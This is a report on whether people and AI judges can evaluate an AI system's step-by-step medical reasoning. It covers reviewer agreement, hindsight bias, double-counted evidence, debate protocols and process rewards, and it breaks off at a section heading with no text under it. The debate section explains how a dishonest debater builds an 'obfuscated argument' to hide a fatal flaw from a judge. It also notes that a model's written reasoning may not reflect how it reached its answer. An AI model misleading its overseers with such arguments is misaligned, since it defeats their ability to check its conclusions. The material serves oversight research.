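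A doctor's explanation, like an AI system's written reasoning, may be a poor record of how she reached her answer. Reviewers who rely on either one may misidentify the cause of an error. But hospitals have other grounds for trusting a doctor, including her training and her results with earlier patients. A new AI system may have a much shorter history, and its results can change with the next version.

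Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that outsiders who were told only about the situation often guessed the reasons participants gave. People seem to explain themselves partly by drawing on shared ideas about what makes a reason sensible. A language model has learned from enormous numbers of human explanations and could plausibly do the same. Its reasons would then sound convincing whether or not they influenced the answer.

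Other psychologists, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, replied that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a problem than when asked for their reasons later. A trace that comes before the answer is closer to thinking aloud, which is another reason to prefer it to an explanation written afterwards. But the comparison is loose, because a person thinking aloud describes thoughts she has anyway, while a model's written reasoning is part of how it produces the answer.

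One advantage of AI systems is that evaluators can rerun them without the consultant's note as often as they like. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend testing faithfulness in a separate experiment instead of asking reviewers to score it from the text.

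## Can reviewers agree on which step was wrong?

Reviewers can agree quite well on which step was wrong if they have written rules and a narrow task. Without those, even experts may agree barely more often than they would by chance. High agreement can mislead, because two reviewers may make the same mistake.

### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers of a wrong diagnosis usually know how the case ended. This exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient whom one doctor diagnoses with flu and another, two days later, with pneumonia. A reviewer who knows about the pneumonia may decide that the first doctor missed it, although it may not have been detectable on the first day.

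Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether experts could identify cognitive biases in written accounts of how a doctor had investigated a case. Thirty-seven physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis each read eight ambiguous cases and chose from a list the biases that seemed to be present. The ending implied that the doctor's diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

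The participants reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, hardly better than chance. Sherbino, who co-wrote the study, and Frank review it in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*. They add that 8% of reviewers thought the doctor had made an error when the ending fitted the diagnosis, and 60% when it didn't.

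The cases were deliberately ambiguous, and the medical literature defines many biases loosely, so experts might agree more if they had full records and better definitions. But the result still casts doubt on any count of errors in which a reviewer infers a doctor's bias from a record, as Graber's team did when they found premature closure to be the most common problem.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch experiment that separates two effects of knowing the outcome. The researchers gave 191 physicians descriptions of emergency care and randomly varied the ending. Physicians who learned that a patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% for those who were not told the outcome (hindsight bias). The ending also changed how physicians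 rated the care itself (outcome bias). The table shows how many rated the care as adequate.

| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The descriptions in brackets give the quality of care that the case designers intended. In a fourth case, with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. A bad outcome lowered reviewers' opinion of care most when the care was good, while a good outcome seems to have made poor care look better, although the groups were small. Reviewers of AI reasoning probably have the same weakness. If they know that the system's answer was right, they may accept a bad step, even though stepwise evaluation is supposed to catch bad steps behind right answers.

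### What 85% agreement means

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large collection of medical reasoning in which AI models planted errors. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed it. For 1,000 of the cases, two physicians independently judged which steps were wrong, and they agreed on 84.71% of 5,763 steps.

This sounds high, but two reviewers who marked steps at random would also agree on many of them. Kappa corrects for that.

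Suppose, for illustration, that each physician marks 15% of the steps as wrong. By chance alone, both would call the same step wrong 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and right 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, so they would agree on 74.5% of steps and disagree on 25.5%. The physicians actually disagreed on 15.29%, so kappa would be 1 − 15.29/25.5, or about 0.40. Of the 15 steps in every 100 that each physician marked as wrong, only about seven would be the same.

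| Steps each physician marks as wrong | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree on 84.71% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 58.0% | 0.64 |
| 15% | 74.5% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.15 |

Zheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.691. Their data are closest to the top row, because the models had inserted so many errors that each physician apparently marked about half the steps as wrong. A system's ordinary reasoning presumably contains fewer errors, so 84.71% agreement there would be much weaker evidence that reviewers can agree on which steps are wrong.

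Even 0.691 may overstate how well reviewers agree. The two physicians worked independently, but both saw the same labels proposed by a program, which they could accept or correct. If both accepted a label without much thought, that counted as agreement. The figure therefore measures how consistently physicians correct suggested labels, which is easier than finding errors on their own.

Hospital records give a real example of rare errors. In the Swiss study by Marx and colleagues, the two internists who later classified the errors with DEER agreed in 86.2% of 347 records on whether there had been an error, with a kappa of 0.43. Of the 52 patients in the final count of errors, both internists had seen an error from the start in only 18. Marx and colleagues also report a value of 0.84 for Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that suits data where nearly every case falls into one category. Both coefficients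 are correct, but a hospital that wants to know whether two reviewers find the same errors would learn more from the 18 out of 52.

### Half-right steps and errors that are hard to classify

Some steps are neither right nor wrong. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a small AI model recommend what to do next for 40 real patients in children's urology and explain why. A senior and a junior physician then labelled the 305 segments of its reasoning as correct (52%), incorrect (24%) or uncertain (23%).

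The physicians used "uncertain" for segments that were vague, incomplete or only partly true, not to express their own doubt. One such segment attributed a boy's pain to a "benign vascular or mechanical cause". The segments averaged 40 words, which is long enough to contain both a true statement and a false one. Shorter segments might have produced fewer uncertain labels.

An evaluator reporting a single error rate must decide how to count these segments. Kohli and colleagues counted them as problems and got a rate of 48%, but it would have been 24% if they had counted them as acceptable. They don't report how often the two physicians agreed, so we also can't tell whether another pair would have used the uncertain label as often.

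Reviewers agreed much more closely in a study of cancer records. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors in GPT-4's reasoning into a three-level taxonomy, from broad groups down to nine specific types. Two reviewers reached a kappa between 0.85 and 0.89 at every level. The specific types include confirmation bias and anchoring bias, the kind of label that the experts in Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues' study could not agree on.

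The reviewers had a written rubric that turned each bias into a question about the text. For confirmation bias, they asked whether the model had skipped the step of checking that its information was appropriate for the answer. Two people can answer that consistently without knowing what happened inside the model. The high kappa shows that the rubric is clear, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had a bias in the psychologists' sense.

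Kenaston and colleagues then asked three AI models from 2024 and early 2025 to apply the taxonomy to about 600 responses. They conclude that the models detected errors adequately but could not reliably classify them. On the 120 responses that contained an error, the models' labels matched the human label 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions.

Overall accuracy hides this. The models were right 76% to 83% of the time, but 80% of the responses contained no error, so a program that always answered "no error" would have scored 80%.

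### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose that two reviewers read the AI system's reasoning about the woman with the swollen calf. They could disagree for at least five reasons.

| Question | One reviewer | The other reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a step end? | "The X-ray shows a shadow, so she has an infection" is one wrong step | It is a correct observation followed by a wrong inference |
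| How specific must a diagnosis be? | "A circulation problem in the lung" is close enough | Only "pulmonary embolism" will do |
| Does an omission count? | The system never mentions the calf, which is an error | Every sentence it wrote is defensible |
| Do later steps inherit an error? | Antibiotics are wrong because she doesn't have pneumonia | Antibiotics suit pneumonia, so only the diagnosis is wrong |
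| How likely was each disease? | Embolism should have come first | Pneumonia was a reasonable first guess |

Written rules can largely settle where a step ends, how specific a diagnosis must be and whether later steps inherit an error, because these are choices about marking, not medicine. The choice about inheritance can greatly change how much reviewers appear to agree. If a ten-step trace has a mistake in the third step and all the later steps depend on it, a reviewer who lets errors carry forward marks eight steps as wrong, while one who marks only the origin marks one. They agree on three of the ten steps, with a kappa of about 0.05, although they have the same opinion of what happened.

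Studies differ in how they count errors that follow from an earlier error. Kenaston and colleagues' reviewers marked the first departure from sound reasoning and did not count its consequences separately. Kohli and colleagues told AI judges of mathematical reasoning to mark as wrong any step based on an earlier error, but their instructions for medical reasoning contain no such rule. Error rates from studies with different rules aren't comparable.

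Omissions are harder to agree on, because a rule that counts essential omissions as errors still leaves reviewers to decide what is essential. In *DDx-TRACE*, the physicians who decided which scans were essential agreed 75.2% of the time (kappa 0.360). *MedPRMBench* counts it as an error to recommend a CT scan with contrast dye without mentioning the patient's kidney function, but it also counts unnecessary tests as errors, so someone still has to decide which checks a particular patient needs. *MiraMind* (2025), a test of reasoning about mental health, had a similar problem because its evaluators could differ on whether a piece of reasoning was necessary or the system could have shortened it.

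Training helps reviewers apply the rules and supplies medical knowledge they may lack. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) breaks medical calculations into parts such as choosing a formula and doing the arithmetic. In that study, an AI system's error analysis agreed with the experts more often than non-experts did. Training seems to help less with hindsight bias. The participants in Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues' study belonged to a society that studies diagnostic error, but knowing how a case ended still swayed them. Among Plaum and colleagues' physicians, years of experience made no difference to this bias.

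Hiding the outcome is a more promising remedy. A reviewer could assess the steps before learning whether the answer was right, and record any changes afterwards. PCAST wanted fingerprint examiners to do something similar by documenting a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. But a reviewer who doesn't know the answer will miss some real errors.

Adding reviewers helps when they disagree because of random slips. If each reviewer judges a step correctly 80% of the time and their slips are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The kidney study had a coefficient of 0.36, and the estimate that it would need nearly thirty specialists also assumes independent slips.

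But adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they share, and it can make a panel more consistently wrong. In the abdominal pain case, 84% of physicians who weren't told the outcome accepted the care, but 56% of those who knew the outcome was bad rated the same care as inadequate. A random panel of three physicians who knew the outcome would reject the care by majority about 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so about 89% of the time.

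These remedies don't remove real medical uncertainty. If 60% of competent doctors would put pneumonia first and 40% would put embolism first, a large panel will almost always vote for pneumonia, but that doesn't make choosing embolism an error. Zwaan and Singh suggest that reviewers rate on a scale whether an error occurred, instead of answering yes or no, which at least shows which cases were close.

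Some disagreement that looks like medical uncertainty may come from incomplete cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses physicians' grades of AI answers to health questions. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. Supplying that information would be worthwhile but wouldn't bring general agreement, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

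### When AI judges agree with each other

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers often have one AI model mark another's reasoning and use a second AI judge as a check. If the two judges agree, the instructions are probably clear enough for similar systems to apply in the same way, but the marks may still be wrong.

Kohli and colleagues asked eight models to judge the urology segments. Qwen3-30B accepted 292 of the 305 segments, and GPT-OSS-20B accepted 286. Since they rejected only 13 and 19, the two must have agreed on at least 273 segments, or 90%. Yet they agreed with the physicians only 52% and 56% of the time. Of the 145 segments that the physicians had flagged, at least 124 were accepted by both models. Two judges who accept nearly everything would agree about 90% of the time by chance alone, so a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have revealed a problem that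 the raw figure does not.

The instructions explain only part of the gap with the physicians. The judges could answer only "correct" or "incorrect" and had no label for vague or half-true segments, but the physicians had labelled 74 of the 145 flagged segments as plainly incorrect. GPT-5.4-mini, which rejected more of the flagged segments than any of the other seven judges, rejected 63, so it must have accepted at least 11 of those 74. Stronger models might do better, as most of these were small or inexpensive.

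Asking the same judge several times adds little. Zheng and colleagues had four leading models each mark a set of 800 questions five times, and combining the five attempts changed their scores by less than one point out of 100. The models were consistent, but the best model tested on the full set, GPT-5.4, scored only 75.4. This score averages how well a judge identifies wrong steps and how well it identifies right ones.

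Disagreement between AI judges can be more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one judge is wrong or the categories are unclear. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorts faulty medical reasoning into three types. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with an automated pipeline on 88% of cases of one type but only 44% of another, with a kappa of 0.30. Two clinically trained students also disagreed mainly about the boundary between those two types, which suggests the definitions need work.

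Agreement with people is better evidence, though it depends on which people. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which studies AI agents on problems with checkable answers, compared the error labels of GPT-5.6-sol with those of two human reviewers. The model agreed with one reviewer 84.5% of the time and with the other 91.5%. Average agreement was 88.0%, with a kappa of 0.538, about as good as the agreement between the two people. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 74%, close to the level in the illustration where 15% of steps are marked as wrong.

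Human labels may also depend partly on AI judgments. *MedPRMBench* dropped 1,600 cases, about 11% of the total, because fewer than two of three AI models supported the physician's correction. Some of those corrections were probably mistakes, but others may have fixed errors that AI models tend to overlook. An AI judge that overlooks the same errors as those three models will look better with these cases removed.

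Because researchers know which errors they planted, they can measure which kinds a judge misses. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on part of their collection and tested it on the rest. It caught 97.5% of the steps with numerical errors but only 53.4% of those where the reasoning had skipped a necessary precondition. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to check doses, but would still need a person to catch omissions, such as the failure to ask about the knee operation.

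## Can every step be right and the judgement still be wrong?

An AI system's diagnosis can be wrong even when reviewers agree that every step in its reasoning is right. Sometimes this is only bad luck, as when a careful doctor sees a patient with a rare disease. In other cases each step is reasonable but the conclusion isn't, even on the evidence available at the time. An evaluator can remove a cascading error by correcting an earlier result, but that doesn't help when the earlier results are all correct.

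### Proofs and diagnoses

In a deductive proof, valid steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so a reviewer who has confirmed every premise and step has nothing left to check. New information can't undo the result either, because the conclusion still follows from the original premises.

Diagnosis rarely works like this. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer, 2025) gives it as an example of defeasible reasoning, in which people draw conclusions without being certain of them. The premises of a good defeasible argument support its conclusion, but they can be true while the conclusion is false (*Defeasible Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

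The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of new information that can defeat such an argument. Suppose the AI system infers from the breathless woman's fever and the shadow on her X-ray that she has an infection. A CT scan that shows a clot with dead tissue behind it is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe the shadow is something else. An X-ray from two years ago with the same shadow is an undercutting defeater, because it means the shadow is no longer a reason to think she has an infection, though she may still have one.

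In a diagnosis, a later fact can remove the support for an earlier step that a reviewer was right to accept. This doesn't happen in a proof, where a valid line stays valid whatever follows. A reviewer who compares each step of a diagnosis only with the text before it won't notice the lost support.

### Small doubts accumulate

When the steps in an argument are independent, their chances of being right multiply. If a diagnosis depends on ten such steps, each 95% likely to be right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time has good reason to accept each of them, but not to rely on the whole argument. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a similar puzzle, the preface paradox. An author believes every statement in her book, but she also believes that at least one is false, because she knows that long books contain mistakes.

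The steps of a real diagnosis are seldom independent, since one misunderstanding can cause mistakes in several of them. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the mistakes always occur together. If no two mistakes ever occur together, the ten risks add up to a 50% chance that some step is wrong, which leaves a 50% chance that all are right.

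If an argument has ten independent steps, each must be right about 99.5% of the time for all ten to be right together 95% of the time. Few reviewers could tell a step that is 95% likely to be right from one that is 99.5% likely, but that difference determines whether the whole argument deserves much trust.

The 60% is the chance that the argument contains no mistake. The chance that the diagnosis is correct may be higher, because a faulty argument can still reach the right disease. Doubts also accumulate only when the conclusion needs every step. When several findings independently point to the same disease, each one makes the diagnosis more likely.

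### The same evidence counted twice

Doctors measure the strength of a finding with a likelihood ratio. *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood ratios* (2005) defines it as the percentage of ill people with a given result divided by the percentage of well people with the same result. If 40% of patients with an embolism had recent surgery, and 10% of similar patients without one did, the ratio for recent surgery is 4. To update a diagnosis, a doctor multiplies the odds:

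odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. Before using the woman's history, the system puts the probability of an embolism at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. It then assigns a likelihood ratio of 4 each to her surgery and her several days in bed.

| What the bed rest adds once the surgery is known | Odds of an embolism | Probability |
|---|---|---|
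| Nothing (ratio of 1) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| A little (ratio of 1.5) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| As much as it would alone (ratio of 4) | 16 to 9 | 64% |

The woman was in bed because of the surgery. If nearly everyone who has this operation spends days in bed, whether or not a clot forms, the bed rest is not further evidence of a clot, and the right answer is 31%. A system that reports 64% has used correct ratios for surgery and bed rest and multiplied them correctly, but it has wrongly treated the two as independent.

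Two scores that doctors use for suspected embolism avoid this mistake. In *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, the Wells score gives the same 1.5 points for recent immobilisation, surgery or both. *Diagnostic Strategy for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in Emergency Departments* describes the newer 4PEPS score, which also has a single item for surgery, a leg cast and bed rest.

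*Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) gives a real example from a study of 5,556 fetuses, about 6% of which had Down syndrome. On ultrasound, a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck has a likelihood ratio of 7 for the condition, and a nasal bone that isn't visible has a ratio of 27.8. Multiplying the ratios gives a probability of 92.5% for a fetus with both signs. But of the 194 fetuses that had both, 158 (81%) had Down syndrome. The chance that such a fetus is unaffected is therefore 19%, more than twice the 7.5% that multiplying gives.

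The signs overlap because the neck fluid thins and the nasal bone hardens as a fetus grows, so a healthy fetus that develops slowly can show both. Newman and Kohn give two other reasons why findings may be dependent. The findings may measure the same thing, as blue skin and a low oxygen reading do, or a severe form of the disease may produce both. Newman and Kohn think dependence is probably usual.

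When two findings are strongly correlated, *Honey authenticity*, a paper on forensic reports about food fraud, suggests the cautious remedy of counting only one. But this can discard real evidence. The missing nasal bone alone gives a probability of 64%, which is further from the true 81% than the result of multiplying.

Whether findings overlap can also depend on the disease. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a painful, swollen and red knee. In arthritis all three are signs of one inflammation, but a slipped disc in the back can cause knee pain without swelling or redness. A reviewer therefore has to consider the possible diagnoses to decide which findings overlap.

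### True statements that mislead

The system might write that the woman has a fever, that her X-ray shows a shadow, and that an infection is the most common cause of the two together. All of this is true, but it leaves out her calf and her operation. Adding those facts could change the diagnosis, whereas the conclusion of a proof would still follow if someone added missing facts.

Readers also fill gaps with assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people conclude there is no flight at a certain time when an airline's database lists none. This conclusion is correct if the list is complete. A system that reads a hospital record with no mention of the patient's legs may similarly conclude that they are normal, when nobody examined them.

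Research on fact-checking has many examples of true statements that mislead. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) mentions the boast "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of anyone who has never played. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines biographies in which AI models mixed up people with the same name. A program that checked each fact separately accepted these biographies because each fact was true of somebody. One model scored 2.9 percentage points higher than another under this method, but 4.8 points lower when the scoring considered whom each fact was about.

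The order of true statements matters too. "Her calf was swollen, and she had a knee operation" suggests an old problem with the leg, while "She had a knee operation, and her calf was swollen" suggests a clot. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic checkers detect such changes. They had an AI model divide each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them as a story in the new order. In one example, a man's violence seems to result from a woman's outing with someone else, although the violence came first in the original summary.

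A checker then scored the true and the shuffled summaries against the original text. The table shows roughly how often it scored the true summary higher, so 50% is no better than guessing. All three methods used the same model, GPT-4o mini.

| Method | True summary scored higher |
|---|---|
| Check each fact separately | 50.5% |
| Judge the whole text at once | 64.2% |
| Check each fact, then check the order of events | 65.3% |

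Checking the facts separately was unsurprisingly useless here, because the researchers had built the false summaries out of true events. Adding one check on how the facts relate made the method about as good as reading the whole text. Neither approach worked well, although current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that even a valid deduction from true premises can mislead, because people infer more from a sentence than it strictly implies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, agrees that this is a real limit. It also found no criterion in the literature to guarantee that splitting a claim into small facts preserves its truth. The objection is weaker for arithmetic. The survey describes a program that checks financial claims and accepted none of 600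 false ones, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

A careful doctor could notice the missing calf or the double counting, but some long arguments contain a flaw that even their author can't find. Researchers came across this problem while studying debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One system defends an answer by dividing it into smaller claims, and a second system picks one of these to attack. The first then divides that claim, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge without reading the whole argument.

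Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

A coin shows how it works. A debater wants to defend the false claim that the woman has pneumonia. He hides a coin under a cup without looking at it, and makes two claims:

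1. The coin shows heads.
2. If the coin shows heads, the woman has pneumonia.

Together these imply that she has pneumonia. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody knows which. It is the second if the coin shows heads and the first if it shows tails.

The debater can use new coins to split each claim in a similar way, giving four claims, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Each is 99.9% likely to be true, but the argument is certain to be wrong. This is the worst case for accumulated doubt, in which mistakes never occur together and the small risks add up in full.

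In a real argument, the debater replaces the coins with claims that sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano recommend claims that an honest expert might make and that each have about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. They thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so these arguments may be easier to refute than they seemed.

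The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. In the physics experiments, two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when the debaters had worked out less than half of each argument. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws.

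### Debates that allow for hidden flaws

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described obfuscated arguments as an active area of research. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge and labels it too high or too low.

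If one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points and the prover will gain little from the flaw.

The disadvantage is that some correct arguments also lose. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with a prover who says that most published papers support some assumption.

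If the prover says that two thirds of the papers support it, but the true share is no more than half, the prover must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the papers listed as supporting will find a misreported one with a probability of at least

(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single misreported paper can reverse the majority, and the opponent's chance of finding it is 1 in 50. Under the 2026 rules, the opponent can object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the prover then loses.

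When the prover has to avoid sensitive arguments, the opponent can find flaws with far less work. Suppose a debate has three levels, each claim is split into 99 smaller ones at each level, and the opponent has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false claim each time. A debate then has at least a 1/64 chance of ending at a false claim. About 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of finding one, while a full check would cover 970,299 claims (99³). Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns verdicts on claims.

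Such results are more relevant to some diagnoses than to others. A diagnosis of embolism based on an operation, a swollen calf and sudden breathlessness can still hold if one of them is discounted, but a diagnosis based on a chain of ten inferences may not. The proofs also assume that people can easily check whether the smaller claims, if true, would settle the larger one. This check is fairly easy for a majority vote among papers, but it may be the hardest part of diagnosing a patient with conflicting findings.

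An earlier version of the 2025 paper on obfuscated arguments had a hard-to-see error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the six authors later found and corrected the error.

Tests of debate with real judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but gave AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though either change could plausibly be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four supervision games in which debate had the highest success rate. In all four, the success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

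### Checking how the steps fit together

A defender of stepwise evaluation can reply that reviewers should also check how the steps relate to each other. They could ask whether the argument is complete, whether its findings overlap, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence as a whole. Some of these questions are much easier to answer than others.

| What the reviewer checks | Question about the breathless woman | Who could answer it |
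|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the argument mention every abnormal finding in her record? | A hospital clerk with enough time |
| Completeness | Did the system fail to ask about anything important? | Someone who knows which diseases are possible |
| Dependence | Do most people stay in bed after this operation? | A nurse on the surgical ward |
| Dependence | How much does the bed rest add once the surgery is known? | Someone with data on patients who had both |
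| Overall fit | Do all the findings together favour pneumonia over embolism? | Someone who could make the diagnosis |

The number of dependence checks can become very large. Ten findings form only 45 pairs, but they can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. Newman and Kohn point out that even large studies may have too few patients to measure the rarer combinations. The estimator in a debate has the same difficulty. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, its work grows exponentially with the number of claims it considers together, so they keep that number small.

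Barnes and Christiano added both kinds of check to their debates. To catch misleading implications, they let the debaters dispute which answer was better given everything said in that round. To catch dependence, they made each probability conditional on the earlier claims. The coin argument shows the limit of the second check. An honest debater can give the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second no chance if the first is true. But if the coin shows heads, "If the coin shows heads, the woman has pneumonia" is true only if she has pneumonia, so the judge has to answer the original question to decide whether the honest debater is right.

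As a rough test, a check remains smaller than the case if a reviewer can complete it without having an opinion on the diagnosis. The clerk and the nurse in the table can do this, but the person who weighs pneumonia against embolism can't, and is in effect judging the whole case again.

Doctors already include such a judgement in scores that look like simple addition. One item in both the Wells score and 4PEPS is whether embolism is the most likely diagnosis. In 4PEPS it is worth 5 points, more than any other item. The invented woman loses 1 point for her age and gains 2 for the operation and 3 for her calf. If nothing else on the list applies, she has 4 points, and her doctor can rule out an embolism when her D-dimer is below 1,000 micrograms per litre. If the doctor also thinks embolism is the most likely diagnosis, she has 9 points, and the limit falls to 580. If her D-dimer is 800, whether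 she gets a scan depends on that one opinion.

An overall judgement is still useful. Examiners found that global ratings captured the skill of experienced doctors better than checklists did, and the reviewer may judge better with the findings already laid out and checked. But the clerk can no longer supervise a diagnosis she couldn't make herself, and allowing her to do so was the most ambitious reason for dividing the work into steps. A reviewer who concludes only that the whole doesn't fit also doesn't know which part to repair.

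Hospitals can avoid some of these errors by listing in advance the known facts that would undermine a diagnosis. For example, a rule could require the system to ask about recent surgery and have someone examine the legs before anyone accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia in a breathless patient. A clerk can confirm that both checks were done without knowing why they matter. Such a rule works only for dangers that doctors have already thought of, so an unusual patient still needs someone who can consider the whole case.

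## Does checking steps prevent more errors than checking answers?

Checking steps is worthwhile if it prevents more errors than checking the final answer, even if it misses some. Developers can use step checks to train AI systems, and doctors can use them to catch a system's mistakes. In training, rewarding good steps as well as right answers has raised accuracy on several medical tests, usually by a few percentage points. There is less evidence about doctors. A trial in Pakistan found that wrong AI advice misled doctors, but it didn't test whether seeing the AI's steps would have protected them.

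### Two kinds of reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score called a reward, and training makes the better-scoring text more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps. Process rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second AI model that estimates whether each step is correct.

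Suppose a model diagnoses the breathless woman eight times, answering "embolism" twice and "pneumonia" six times. An outcome reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A common training method called GRPO then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The two right answers get +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58. Every word in an answer receives the same adjustment. If one of the pneumonia answers began with an excellent summary of the operation and the swollen calf, training makes that summary less likely, along with the mistake that followed. If one of the embolism answers was a lucky guess, training makes that guess more likely. A process reward can score the good and bad parts of an answer differently.

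A reward model can also improve results without further training of the system that writes the answers. The system writes many solutions and the reward model picks the best.

### Early results in mathematics

In their early comparison on school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models. For the process version, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The outcome version was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. The table shows four of the resulting systems, all of which also used a reward model to pick among 96 solutions.

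| Reward during training | First imitated human solutions? | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Outcome reward model | No | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Outcome reward model | Yes | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Process reward model | Yes | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, and their results are almost the same. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to recognise bad steps without step labels. Its scores agreed better with people's marks for the steps than with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on. The researchers warn that this may apply only to arithmetic problems, where it is hard to get the right answer through incorrect steps.

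Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step labels had a clear advantage on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. In their test, a system wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model chose one. They didn't train the system that wrote the solutions. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

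The advantage held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where each method chose among 100 solutions. The process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their performance may not be due only to the type of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, and the one trained on step labels still performed better. However, those labels came from the large process reward model, because human labels would have cost too much.

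The scoring rule multiplies the probabilities that each step in a solution is correct, so a careful solution that spells out every step can score lower than a shorter one that is no more reliable.

### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

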